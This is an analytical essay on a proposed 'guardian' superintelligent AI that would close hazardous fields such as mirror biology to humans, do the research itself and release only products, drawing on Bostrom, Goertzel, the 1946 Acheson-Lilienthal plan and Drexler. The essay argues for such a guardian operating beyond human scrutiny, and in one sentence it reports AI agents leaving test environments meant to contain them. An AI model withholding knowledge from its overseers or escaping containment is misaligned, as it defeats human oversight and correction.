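# A guardian AI that does hazardous research itself and releases only the products

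## The proposal and the five premises it rests on

Product-only release is a proposed policy for fields of research that promise large benefits but whose findings could also let a few people kill on a vast scale. A superintelligent AI would close such a field to human researchers and do the research itself. It would give people the resulting medicines, materials and devices, but keep secret how they work and how to make them. The proposal is part of a longer debate about whether a civilisation can keep making discoveries indefinitely without making one that destroys it.

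Mirror bacteria, which nobody has built yet, are a concrete example. Each would be a copy of an ordinary bacterium with every molecule replaced by its mirror image. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them, so they would spread unchecked and drive many species to extinction. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) recounts how researchers working towards mirror life set out the dangers together in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. Now suppose that an AI far more capable than any person made that decision for everyone. It shuts the laboratories, stops anyone from opening new ones, and carries on the work alone in a sealed facility. Some years later it supplies a drug, derived from that work, that cures a common and deadly infection. Doctors can prescribe the drug and see their patients recover, but the AI will not tell them why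 it works, and no factory run by people can make it.

The guardian in this story is a superintelligent AI, assumed to be aligned with human interests, that can detect and stop dangerous technological work anywhere. Mirror biology has become a restricted field, an area of research closed to humans because understanding it could enable a catastrophe. Understanding the drug here means knowing why it works, not just that it works, well enough to predict its effects, repair its failures and produce variations on it. That knowledge might also take someone some of the way towards making the bacterium.

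### What a ban would cost, and why it would leak

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people who draw one cannot put it back. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has by then moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means the present order, in which states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.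 He counts as devastation the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, or anything at least as bad. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual in which Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that an atomic bomb can be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. In the counterfactual, the United States might have banned nuclear physics outside high-security government facilities, but Bostrom expects such a ban to fail. Expelled students would speculate about the reason for it, and some would guess correctly and tell their friends.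 An opponent of the ban would publish the secret, careless or disgruntled employees would reveal it, spies would carry it abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it for themselves.

A guardian would close several of these routes, because it has no disgruntled employees and can reach laboratories in every country. But it could not so easily stop a dismissed physicist from thinking, and she could infer from a narrow prohibition where to look.

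Even a successful ban on a field of research would give up any benefits the field had to offer. Bostrom thinks that stopping technological development altogether would lose so much that it would count as an existential catastrophe, which he calls permanent stagnation. He does accept narrow bans where little is lost. For instance, he would discourage laser isotope separation, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make weapons-grade uranium easier to produce. Product-only release is meant for the harder cases, where the same research produces both cures and weapons.

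The closest proposal in his paper is that customers order DNA from a few closely monitored providers instead of buying their own synthesis machines. A guardian would go much further because it would also withhold the research behind its products, whereas a biologist who orders DNA today normally knows what the sequence is for.

### Information that nobody can take back

A regulator can recall a faulty drug and an army can seize a stock of uranium, but neither can make people forget dangerous knowledge. An earlier paper, *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen (a data hazard), or a general idea without details (an idea hazard). For example, the idea of building a bomb from a fission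 reaction may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes merely demonstrating that something is possible makes imitation more likely to succeed.

Bostrom adds the attention hazard, in which publicity makes a potent fact more prominent, even one already in print. An adversary has an enormous number of possible methods to search through, and anything that shortens the search helps him. Clumsy concealment can also help him, because a person who notices that others are hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. He cites the dispute over whether journals should publish certain avian flu experiments, which may have drawn more notice to the results than quiet publication would have.

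A guardian therefore reveals that a field contains something dangerous when it closes the field, and that a cure is possible when it releases one. The policy can work only if these leaks are small.

Leaks from a guardian might not stay small. Writing about military research, Bostrom speculates that secrets may leak faster as the leader gets further ahead, so a country may be unable to keep secrets once it is more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemies. A guardian would be many generations ahead of human science. But Bostrom is discussing leaders whose enemies have spies and can watch their tactics. A guardian that works alone exposes less, and most of what it exposes is its products.

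### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an AI that would protect people from their own technology while they worked out what to do next. It would be only mildly superhuman, "as far above humans as humans are above apes", with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its fixed goals would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. Within 200 years it would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also allowed for a version that never cedes control and permanently holds off the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence.

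Goertzel rests his case on five premises: nobody can practicably halt technological progress; progress lets people do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources; humans will become less and less able to monitor it; a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity; and a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable. He marks only the last as a value judgement, and it explains the Nanny's time limit. He concedes that the idea is odious and compares it to government, which he also finds odious and necessary.

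He does not discuss who would investigate the dangerous fields in the meantime, or who would hold the results. This matters because two of the Nanny's goals conflict. Abolishing disease would almost certainly require a great deal of biological research, some of which may be exactly what the Nanny has to prevent. He writes that after 200 years of research and development under the Nanny's protection, people would have a much better idea of what is possible, which suggests that he expected humans to go on learning. Under product-only release, they might end that period with superb medicine but no better understanding of the restricted fields than they had at the start.

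His Nanny is also strongly inhibited from taking any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. If the research were secret, only the AI could judge whether people would have opposed it.

Older designs, such as the Atomic Development Authority that the United States proposed in 1946 and the limited assemblers that Eric Drexler described in 1986, also addressed who should do the dangerous work.

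### The argument

Put as an argument, the case for product-only release has five premises.

1. In some fields, widely held understanding is enough for a catastrophe.
2. Most of the benefit of those fields lies in products that people can use without that understanding.
3. The guardian can do the research safely.
4. The products that it releases give back neither the understanding nor a dangerous capability.
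5. People can safely rely on products that they can neither explain nor make.

If all five premises hold, the guardian should close the fields in question and release the products, because people then get most of the good with little of the danger. The argument can also succeed in part. For example, if premise 2 holds for medicines but not for mathematics, the policy keeps the value of medicines and loses much of the value of mathematics.

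The best support for the first premise comes from Nielsen, who argues that a deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern materials science and molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He sees no way people could have had those benefits without the weapons. He worries most about a possible "recipe for ruin", which *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) defines as a simple, inexpensive, easily followed recipe with which an individual or small group of ordinary education and resources could do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. He expects that people will probably discover some under present institutions, and that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would greatly hasten the discovery.

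His example from physics does not fully support the premise. Knowledge of nuclear fission has spread to every university, yet only nine states have the bomb, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one, because fissile material is hard to get. Nielsen notes that at least two people, prompted by remarks of the weapons designer Ted Taylor, worked out plausible do-it-yourself bomb designs, but that nobody is known to have built them. Premise 1 therefore requires a dual-use field whose materials are also cheap or easy to get. Biology is the most likely candidate because organisms copy themselves. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. Civilisation would probably survive if they made one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, but would probably fall within a few years if they made an agent that could kill billions from a single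 release.

People outside the restricted field would find premise 1 hard to check, because the most direct way to prove that a field holds a recipe for ruin is to describe the recipe, and careful people will not do that. Nielsen counts this among the "persuasion paradoxes". For example, a guardian that closed mirror biology might have excellent reasons but be unable to give them.

He points out that whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends on its surroundings and on the order in which things are invented. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to an immune one. Some fields could therefore reopen once defences were in place. Others might contain what he calls dominant recipes, against which no defence is practical, and the only protection may be to suppress the science that leads to them.

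Premise 2 faces an old objection from the mathematician John von Neumann, whose 1955 essay on surviving technology Nielsen quotes at length. Von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". If that were true without exception, a guardian would have no safe products to release. But he was writing about techniques in the hands of people who understood them. A pill separates benefit from danger better than a textbook does, at least where the benefit is a cure and the danger lies in knowing how to make something else. The objection is stronger against premise 4, because some products are themselves techniques, such as a machine whose ability to build many things makes it both useful and dangerous.

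The worry about premise 3 is accidents. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would not contribute. Bostrom uses the case to show how a competent calculation can hide a large error, and a superintelligence working at the limits of its knowledge could also be wrong. But it could take more time than the Manhattan Project did. If the project's leaders had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, Bostrom suggests, they might have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb. A guardian without rivals could wait ten years to find out whether the danger was real. This makes premise 3 easier to accept than the others, though a guardian working alone would have no independent colleague to catch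 its mistakes.

Premises 4 and 5 depend on what people can learn from a product or do with it, and on how they could come to trust it.

### What the argument assumes

The argument makes two large assumptions, that the guardian is aligned and that its policing works. According to a GreaterWrong wiki entry on the AI Nanny, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that making even a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a fully friendly AI. Nielsen doubts that alignment would be enough, since other groups would build AI systems with fewer scruples. He allows one exception, a single organisation with an aligned ASI that rises to totalitarian dominance. This closely resembles the guardian, but he would rather strengthen institutions and defences across society. Even if both assumptions hold, there is still the narrower question of whether the policy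 would work.

If the policing assumption is strong enough, however, the policy becomes unnecessary. Bostrom holds that extremely effective preventive policing, together with effective global governance, would stabilise most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue research. A guardian that could intercept every harmful act could let people study whatever they liked and stop anyone who tried to use the results to cause harm. By his account, whether interception is feasible depends on how long the harmful act takes, how visible it is, and whether an observer can tell it apart from innocent behaviour. An act that takes a year of laboratory work would be easy to intercept, but even a superintelligent observer might fail to stop one that takes a few minutes with common household materials.

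Releasing only the products makes most sense where the research is slow and easy to detect but using the resulting knowledge is quick and hard to detect. Elsewhere the guardian could monitor the dangerous materials and leave the science open.

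## Two earlier designs: atomic energy in 1946 and nanotechnology in 1986

The American plan for atomic energy in 1946 was based on controlling the dangerous materials while leaving most of the science open. Forty years later the engineer Eric Drexler proposed something comparable for nanotechnology, by which he meant building objects molecule by molecule. Both schemes would have given people the benefits of a technology without access to the part that could destroy them. They are close precedents for product-only release, although both would have withheld less than a guardian would.

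### The Atomic Development Authority

In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the new United Nations set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. To prepare the American position, a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson took advice from five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three men from industry, Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the consultants proposed an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would do all the dangerous work itself.

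The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection, in which each country ran its own atomic industry, promised not to make bombs and let inspectors check. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* they explain that the facts forced them to give this up as the main safeguard. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, sets out their reasons. Many of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would have had to watch every stage and judge what the operators intended. Inspectors would also have needed to know as much as the people they were watching, and few good scientists would have wanted a job that was only policing. The consultants also expected Americans to resent so many foreign inspectors as much as anyone else would.

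With a monopoly, nobody would have to judge intentions. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation. The consultants thought it far easier to spot a forbidden operation than to catch a lawful one breaking the rules. They also believed that nobody could hide a secret programme on a threatening scale, because getting from the mine to the bomb would take so many large and unusual undertakings. A guardian that closed mirror biology completely would have the same advantage, since it could treat any work on mirror bacteria as a breach, whatever the biologist's motives.

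The plan therefore needed a definition of danger. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called an activity dangerous if, either as it stood or after subtle alterations, it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, which were obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning them into a weapon. Uranium mining counted as dangerous even though the miners would still need separation plants and a weapons factory. A reactor that could make bomb material after minor changes also counted. Work with amounts of material that were small compared with what a weapon needs did not count.

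The Authority would have owned or leased every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, surveyed the world for new ones, and run the mines and refineries. It would also have built and operated the enrichment plants and the reactors that produce plutonium, taking over those that the United States had built at Oak Ridge and Hanford during the war. These reactors give off large amounts of heat, so the Authority would have become a major producer of energy, and it could have handed over steam or electricity to the host country to distribute. It would have had sole charge of research on atomic explosives.

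The Authority would supply countries and private firms with "denatured" fuel, which contained an added contaminant that made it unsuitable as an explosive but left it useful in a reactor. The consultants recommended that the Authority lease this fuel and never sell it, so that it could set the conditions of use. A country that wanted a research reactor would submit the design for approval and advice, and then receive a licence and the fuel. The Authority's scientists would visit from time to time to do research and to inspect. Other licences would cover reactors that made radioactive isotopes and, some years later, power stations. Licensed power stations would have nowhere to insert fresh uranium or thorium, so that their operators could not use it to make new bomb material.

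The consultants knew that a determined government could remove the contaminant, and for plutonium the treatment later proved a much weaker barrier than they had hoped. But they also relied on delay and detection. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a government that wanted bombs from a licensed power station would have to shut it down, remove radioactive waste from the fuel, separate out the contaminant and build a weapons plant. The consultants thought this might take two or three years and yield only a few weapons, and that other countries would notice.

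### Why the Authority would study bombs but not own everything

The consultants proposed giving the Authority the sole right to do research on atomic weapons, even though it was created to prevent atomic war. They reasoned that only the best-informed organisation could tell where the line between dangerous and safe work should run. They were not at all sure that the important discoveries about explosives had already been made. If some other material turned out to work in a bomb, the Authority had to be the first to know, so that it could extend the controls. The research might also have peaceful by-products, but they were not its purpose.

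A guardian would be in the same position. It could not recognise the early steps towards a mirror bacterium without understanding how to make one, so it would have to study the field even if it never released a product. This helps the case for product-only release, because making medicines adds less risk when the guardian must do the research anyway than when it enters the field only to make them.

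The consultants nevertheless opposed giving the Authority a monopoly over the whole field. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warns that such a monopoly "would be hard to live under". People would resent its restrictions and might stop supporting the security measures it was meant to serve. It would also bring back, to a lesser degree, the suspicion and deceit that had turned the consultants against inspection. And an Authority with no outside industry or universities to deal with would be prone to "bureaucratic inbreeding".

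So they tried to leave as much open as possible. The clearest case was radioactive tracers for medicine and research, which they saw no safety reason to limit. Small research reactors were the next clearest. They accepted large power stations, a more marginal case, only with some supervision. They thought it unwise to exclude independent experts even from the dangerous activities, whereas a guardian would exclude everyone from them.

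National power stations would still have depended on the Authority, because they could burn only fuel that its plants had already made. Those plants would also generate power. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from a safe station would require about one from a dangerous plant, so about half of all atomic power would have to remain in the Authority's monopoly. A guardian's drugs would similarly depend on its secret research, but the extent of that dependence would be harder to estimate.

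The consultants also admitted that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". For instance, a new method might make denatured fuel usable in a bomb. The Authority would then have to take back something it had already allowed, and the consultants listed how to do so among the hard questions left for later negotiation. Recalling leased fuel from a known list of reactors is difficult but possible. A guardian would have more trouble recalling a drug that millions of people had at home.

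The treatment of thorium shows how publishing a rule can reveal the secret reason for it. In a reactor, thorium absorbs neutrons and turns into uranium-233, which can sustain a chain reaction. Wu points out that this was still an official secret in 1946, so the consultants proposed to keep thorium out of licensed reactors without saying why. They needed the rule for safety and had to publish it for the plan to make sense. But they also wrote that reactors with no added uranium or thorium "will not produce further fissionable material", and an attentive physicist could have worked out the secret from the rule and the rest of the plan.

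Much of the protection came from geography. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* contains no plan for an army, and the consultants assumed that a host country could seize the Authority's plants whenever it chose. They wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar facilities. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the aggressor would need a year or more to make enough bombs to matter in a war.

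The finished design had almost no place for secrecy. The United States would have released its knowledge in stages, and at the end, the consultants wrote, "there will no longer be secrets about atomic energy". They called this the firmest basis of security, since they did not believe that countries could cooperate for long without shared knowledge. They accepted that theoretical information might help a hostile government, but guessed that it would save perhaps a year or so, and possibly no significant time. Building a bomb would still take a major programme lasting many years. In the meantime, American safety would rest on plants and stockpiles, and less and less on keeping knowledge from other countries.

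### Why the plan failed

The plan never got far enough to be tested. President Truman put Bernard Baruch, a financier, in charge of the negotiations, and Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. According to Wu, Baruch's version would have punished any country that broke the rules and denied the great powers a veto over the punishment. Baruch also weakened the Authority's ownership of mines, partly because mining companies objected, and he doubted that denaturing was as useful as the public had come to believe.

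Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and a system of control would follow. He rejected the loss of the veto and called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because it would let foreigners interfere in a country's internal affairs. The two sides also disagreed about whether the Authority should be allowed to do weapons research, which the consultants had thought essential. At the end of 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. By May 1948 the commission had declared an impasse, and the talks ended in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test.

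Wu blames the failure partly on the Americans' reliance on technical argument. They worked out what an effective system would require but gave little thought to whether the Soviet government could accept it. They also never specified the conditions for giving up their own bombs. The Soviet government, which valued secrecy at home, would have had to admit foreign officials and trust the only country that had used the weapon. The commission's scientists concluded that they knew of no technical obstacle to effective control, but the Soviet member treated the finding as hypothetical because most of the information came from the United States and he considered it incomplete.

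A guardian would not need a vote, so the collapse of these talks does not show that its policy would fail. But the Soviet scientist's complaint would apply more strongly to a guardian. He could at least check the American account against his own country's research, and Soviet physicists built a bomb within a few years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had expected them to need twenty years, while the government scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had estimated three or four.

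### Drexler's limited assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would guide chemical reactions precisely enough to build almost any stable structure, including copies of themselves. Nobody has built one. An escaped assembler that could copy itself from common materials might spread like a bacterium, and someone with a general-purpose assembler could use it to make weapons. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), credit Drexler's book with the first discussion of safeguards for such devices.

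Drexler's main safeguard was the limited assembler, a machine that can make only the products its designers built it to make. A family might own one that makes shoes but cannot make a weapon or another assembler. People would get the goods without the general-purpose machine that made the technology dangerous.

He did not want to close the science, so he also proposed sealed laboratories in which researchers could build whatever they liked, including devices meant to be dangerous. In 1991 Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit described the design again in *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future* that the Foresight Institute hosts online. A few cubic microns, they explain, would be a large workspace for machines made of individual molecules. A wall one centimetre thick would be as hard for such a machine to get through as a wall kilometres thick would be for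 a person, and a spark of static electricity could incinerate the contents. Only information could leave the laboratory, so a researcher in Texas could run experiments in one in Maine, keeping the work confidential from her competitors and guaranteeing to regulators that nothing physical got out.

Designs from these laboratories would go through a public safety review before anyone made them for general use. The makers of the first general-purpose assemblers would still know the sequence of cruder tools that had led to them, and another group with their records could follow the same path. Drexler suggested that the developers could destroy those records once they had the limited machines they needed. Anyone who wanted a general assembler would then have to repeat much of the original work.

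He thought all of this would delay the danger, and never claimed that it would remove it. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit assume that someone will eventually evade the regulations and use molecular manufacturing to build new kinds of weapon. They intend the rules to allow time to develop defences, such as medical machines that act as an artificial immune system and others that protect ecosystems. They expect these defences to be by far the hardest of the tasks they discuss, and think that failure could mean disaster.

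Their chapter also divides nanomachines into experimental devices, which must stay in the sealed laboratories, and approved products, which anyone may have. Approved products would be cheap, and the main cost might be a royalty to the designer. If people could easily get what they wanted, few would have a reason to break the safety rules. The limits would be loose enough to cause legitimate researchers little trouble, because rules so tight that people had to break them would encourage underground work. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had a similar worry when they rejected a total monopoly.

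Neither the approved products nor the limited assemblers that built them could copy themselves. In the same chapter, Merkle argues that devices without this ability need only the laws that apply to ordinary goods. This seems too relaxed, because devices that cannot reproduce can still do great damage if a factory makes enough of them, and their safety depends on what they do.

The sealed laboratory also has a gap. Only information can leave, but that can include a tested design for a weapon. The design is harmless as long as nobody outside has a machine that can build it. But if one group acquired a general assembler, every dangerous design that had come out of the laboratories would become usable at once, including any that researchers had spent years legally perfecting.

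Drexler later narrowed what he wanted to forbid. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing does not need small machines that copy themselves. A desktop factory that could not move or live off natural resources could still produce goods on a large scale, including parts for more factories. They wanted to prohibit anything resembling a free-living replicator, which they thought would be hard to build and of little use. They worried more about ordinary weapons made with the new factories, which governments would have a strong incentive to develop, and treated these as an arms control problem. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler again distinguished the manufacturing capabilities in *Engines of Creation* from those in his later technical book, *Nanosystems*.

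If Phoenix and Drexler are right, the main danger of a desktop factory that can make many things is what its owner might ask it to make, rather than the chance of an accident. A limited assembler would therefore still be useful, but its limits would have to cover every harmful product, which is much harder than ruling out self-copying.

### What each design withheld

The Authority would have withheld uranium, plutonium and the plants that process them, and it would have encouraged universities and companies to do their own research. Drexler would have withheld a tool, but let anyone study molecular machines and experiment with them inside a sealed laboratory. He wanted to destroy only one piece of knowledge, the route to the first general assemblers, and he expected other people to find it again. Neither plan would have forbidden people who received a product from knowing how it worked.

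Both designs could let scientific understanding spread freely because a physical obstacle stood between understanding and catastrophe. For the bomb, the obstacle was the scarcity of fissile material, though this was less secure than the consultants believed. Wu notes that prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. For Drexler's nanotechnology, the obstacle was that nobody had built a general assembler. That obstacle could disappear completely, because an assembler that can copy itself needs to be built only once.

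Mirror biology would be a harder case for both designs. It requires no rare ore that an Authority could own. A sealed laboratory could contain the bacteria, but not a complete account of how to make them. Biologists already have general-purpose tools in thousands of laboratories, and the first living mirror cell would copy itself. This is the best reason for a guardian to go further than Lilienthal or Drexler did and withhold the understanding itself.

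A guardian AI that released only the products of its research would give up outside scrutiny, which both the 1946 consultants and Drexler valued. The consultants wanted the nations of the world to be thoroughly informed about the Authority's operations at all times, and Drexler wanted the public to review a device before its release. Outsiders can't provide that scrutiny unless they understand the field well enough to notice a mistake.

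## What can be handed out in place of knowledge, and in which fields

A guardian that nobody else can scrutinise must do every stage of its research itself, from choosing a problem to monitoring patients' responses to treatment. Premise 3, that the guardian can do the research safely, is more plausible for some stages than for others.

Suppose the guardian wants a treatment for infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Animals and plants fight bacteria with small proteins called antimicrobial peptides. *Mirror life* (2025), the Government Office for Science's notes of a meeting of British experts, suggests that mirror-image versions of these peptides might slow the evolution of resistance. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed components. A mirror version uses right-handed ones, which the body's enzymes have trouble breaking down, so the drug lasts longer.

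### One project from start to finish

The guardian would begin by asking whether the problem justifies the hazard. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, quotes three questions that the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall would ask before any experiment that poses a significant threat: whether it addresses a problem that people must solve to protect humanity, whether a group with the right expertise has weighed the benefits and risks, and whether those risks can be minimised. Wain-Hobson, a critic of dangerous virus research, agrees with their verdict against mirror organisms but complains that the same questions should have led them to oppose experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Much therefore depends on who answers the questions, and here the guardian would be the only one answering them.

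It could then do a great deal by simulation. A simulated bacterium cannot infect anyone, and governments already treat simulation leniently. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) generally still permits purely computational work, even when researchers use it to design new biological agents. But a simulation is only as good as the knowledge that goes into it. The British experts thought that people would not understand many of the risks of mirror life unless it was created.

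Experiments on the peptide itself would be fairly safe because it cannot multiply after a spill. Bacteria can, and a few surviving cells might be enough to start an outbreak. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues point out in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024) that accidents happen fairly regularly even in high-containment laboratories, because people make mistakes and equipment fails. A guardian would remove most of the human error, but its pumps and seals would still wear out. Scientists could also make the bacteria dependent on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but the bacteria might evolve to live without it, and anyone who obtained them could engineer away the dependence fairly easily.

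Small risks also accumulate. If an experiment has one chance in 10,000 of an irreversible escape, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 such experiments is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 per cent. Imperiale and Casadevall argue that people must take even the remotest possibility of an escape seriously if it could be existential.

Other experiments are dangerous even when they go perfectly, because success creates the hazard. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), from the American policy institute RAND, warns that once a viable mirror organism exists, the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly. A guardian would keep that knowledge to itself, but the organism would still exist, so the safest course would be never to make one. Premise 3 is therefore plausible only if the guardian declines some experiments, and whatever they would have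 taught is lost. The peptide project would lose nothing, but research into defences against mirror bacteria might. Even there, Adamala and colleagues think that scientists could study how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, and develop detection methods, without building the bacteria.

Next the guardian would design a version fit for release. Its most potent peptide might be long and complex, and chemists would learn from it that someone had solved a hard problem in building large mirror proteins. A shorter one that human chemists could already make would reveal less, so the guardian might reasonably release that one even if it worked somewhat less well.

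Someone then has to review the hazards. The American policy requires a researcher's own institution to assess the risks and benefits of potentially dangerous work before an independent body advises the funding agency. A guardian could have a separately built AI look for flaws in its plans. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, counts such adversarial checks among the advantages of dividing AI into many separate services. But two systems trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

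The review would also have to cover combinations of products, since people might assemble risky systems from safe components, as Drexler (2015) notes in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. After 1,000 releases there would be 499,500 possible pairs, and far more groups of three. A superintelligence might be able to check them all, but a later release could still make dangerous a product that was safe when it came out.

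Manufacturing the peptide may be riskier than discovering it. The British experts said that chemists could not yet produce some promising mirror molecules at scale, and that scalable production was a key motivation for developing mirror organisms. These organisms would be cheap factories, but their ability to multiply would also make them dangerous. The World Health Organization, however, says in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that advances in chemical synthesis could provide enough mirror molecules for medical needs. A guardian would have a strong reason to find a chemical process that does so.

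Distribution would be the simplest stage, since pharmacies could handle the drug like any other. Afterwards the guardian would watch for side effects and resistance, and for anyone else trying to build a mirror organism. According to the British experts, current biological surveillance recognises only natural handedness, so the guardian would need new detectors. If it placed them in public places, people could study them and learn what they detect.

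The guardian would also have to guard against theft throughout the project. It would hold the results of every restricted field in one system, so a single intrusion could release more dangerous knowledge than any human laboratory holds. In 2026, AI agents left test environments that their developers had meant to contain them, which shows how hard it is to seal a computer system, even for the people who build it.

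In a 2015 report, Drexler proposed restarting a problem-solving AI from an earlier saved state so that it did not carry information from one task to the next. He meant this as a restraint on AI systems that people could not trust, but it would also leave less knowledge for a thief to steal. A guardian could give each project to a fresh copy of itself and erase the copy afterwards. However, it would have to keep enough knowledge to repair its products and recognise forbidden work, and a thief might want that knowledge most.

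### Seven forms of release

The guardian could release a project's results in several forms, listed here roughly in order of how much they reveal.

1. A service performed on request. A patient visits a clinic, the guardian treats her, and she takes home only the result.
2. A consumable, such as a pill. The patient uses it up, but a chemist could keep one back and analyse it.
3. A sealed device, such as an implant that destroys its workings if anyone opens it. People can observe what it does for years.
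4. An openable device. A mechanic can take it apart, repair it and copy some of the parts.
5. A bare fact, such as "this compound is safe". Any chemist who can make the compound no longer needs the guardian to supply it.
6. A recipe. Anyone with the right equipment can make the product, and can try varying the steps without knowing why they work.
7. A theory. People can use it to design things that the guardian never considered, including weapons.

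The safety of releasing a bare fact is the hardest to judge. A fact may reveal less about a mechanism than a machine that people can take apart, but the guardian can't withdraw a fact as it can stop making machines. Facts can also reveal more together than they do separately. If the guardian answered 10,000 questions about which compounds were safe, a good chemist might work out the underlying theory from the pattern in the answers.

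A guardian could also offer services without revealing much about how it produces the results. Drexler's 2015 report describes narrow AI specialists that accept a task in a fixed format and return only a result, such as an engineering specification. He wanted to limit what the AI could learn and do, but the fixed format would also limit what customers learned about its methods. He concedes that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much an intelligent system could infer from samples of ordinary knowledge about the world. A guardian would have the same difficulty judging what thousands of curious customers could infer from its results.

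An obvious rule is to choose the form that reveals the least while still delivering the benefit. If a single operation cures a disease, the service is enough. A diabetic in a remote village needs something she can keep at home, so a consumable or a device would be worth the extra exposure. Some benefits come only with the last two forms. For example, a pill doesn't help a teacher explain to her students how the cure works.

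### Mirror-image biology and the test for separation

A field's benefits separate well from its dangers when its products can work without containing the dangerous capability, and when using them doesn't teach people that capability.

Mirror-image biology suits this approach well. The danger comes from mirror organisms that can reproduce, and mirror peptides do not reproduce. A patient who takes a mirror peptide learns nothing about how to build a mirror bacterium, and a chemist who analyses the peptide learns little, since scientists already know how to make small mirror molecules.

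The scientists who warned about mirror organisms in December 2024 made the same distinction. Others had warned about them in *Science* in 1992, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, but the 2024 warning was the first with a thorough analysis. The 38 scientists wrote that mirror organisms should not be created, even with engineered safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. But they recommended no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for drugs and research, as long as the work was not aimed at building a mirror bacterium.

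This line between mirror molecules and mirror life became the common position over the next two years. The British experts, who met in January 2025, warned that banning all mirror research could end useful work on medicines and materials. They suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA to rule out a genome but allow the short strands that might serve as drugs. In February 2026 WHO said that mirror molecules were "not a focus of concern", though perhaps not free of risk, and that creating mirror life offered few foreseeable benefits. *Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high, and called for clear international red lines. BBC Science Focus dates the board's conclusions to March 2026.

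The American policy of 20 July 2026 made part of this a rule by prohibiting federal funding for research that creates mirror organisms. It does not yet stop privately funded work, and a complete ban would require new legislation, according to the policy.

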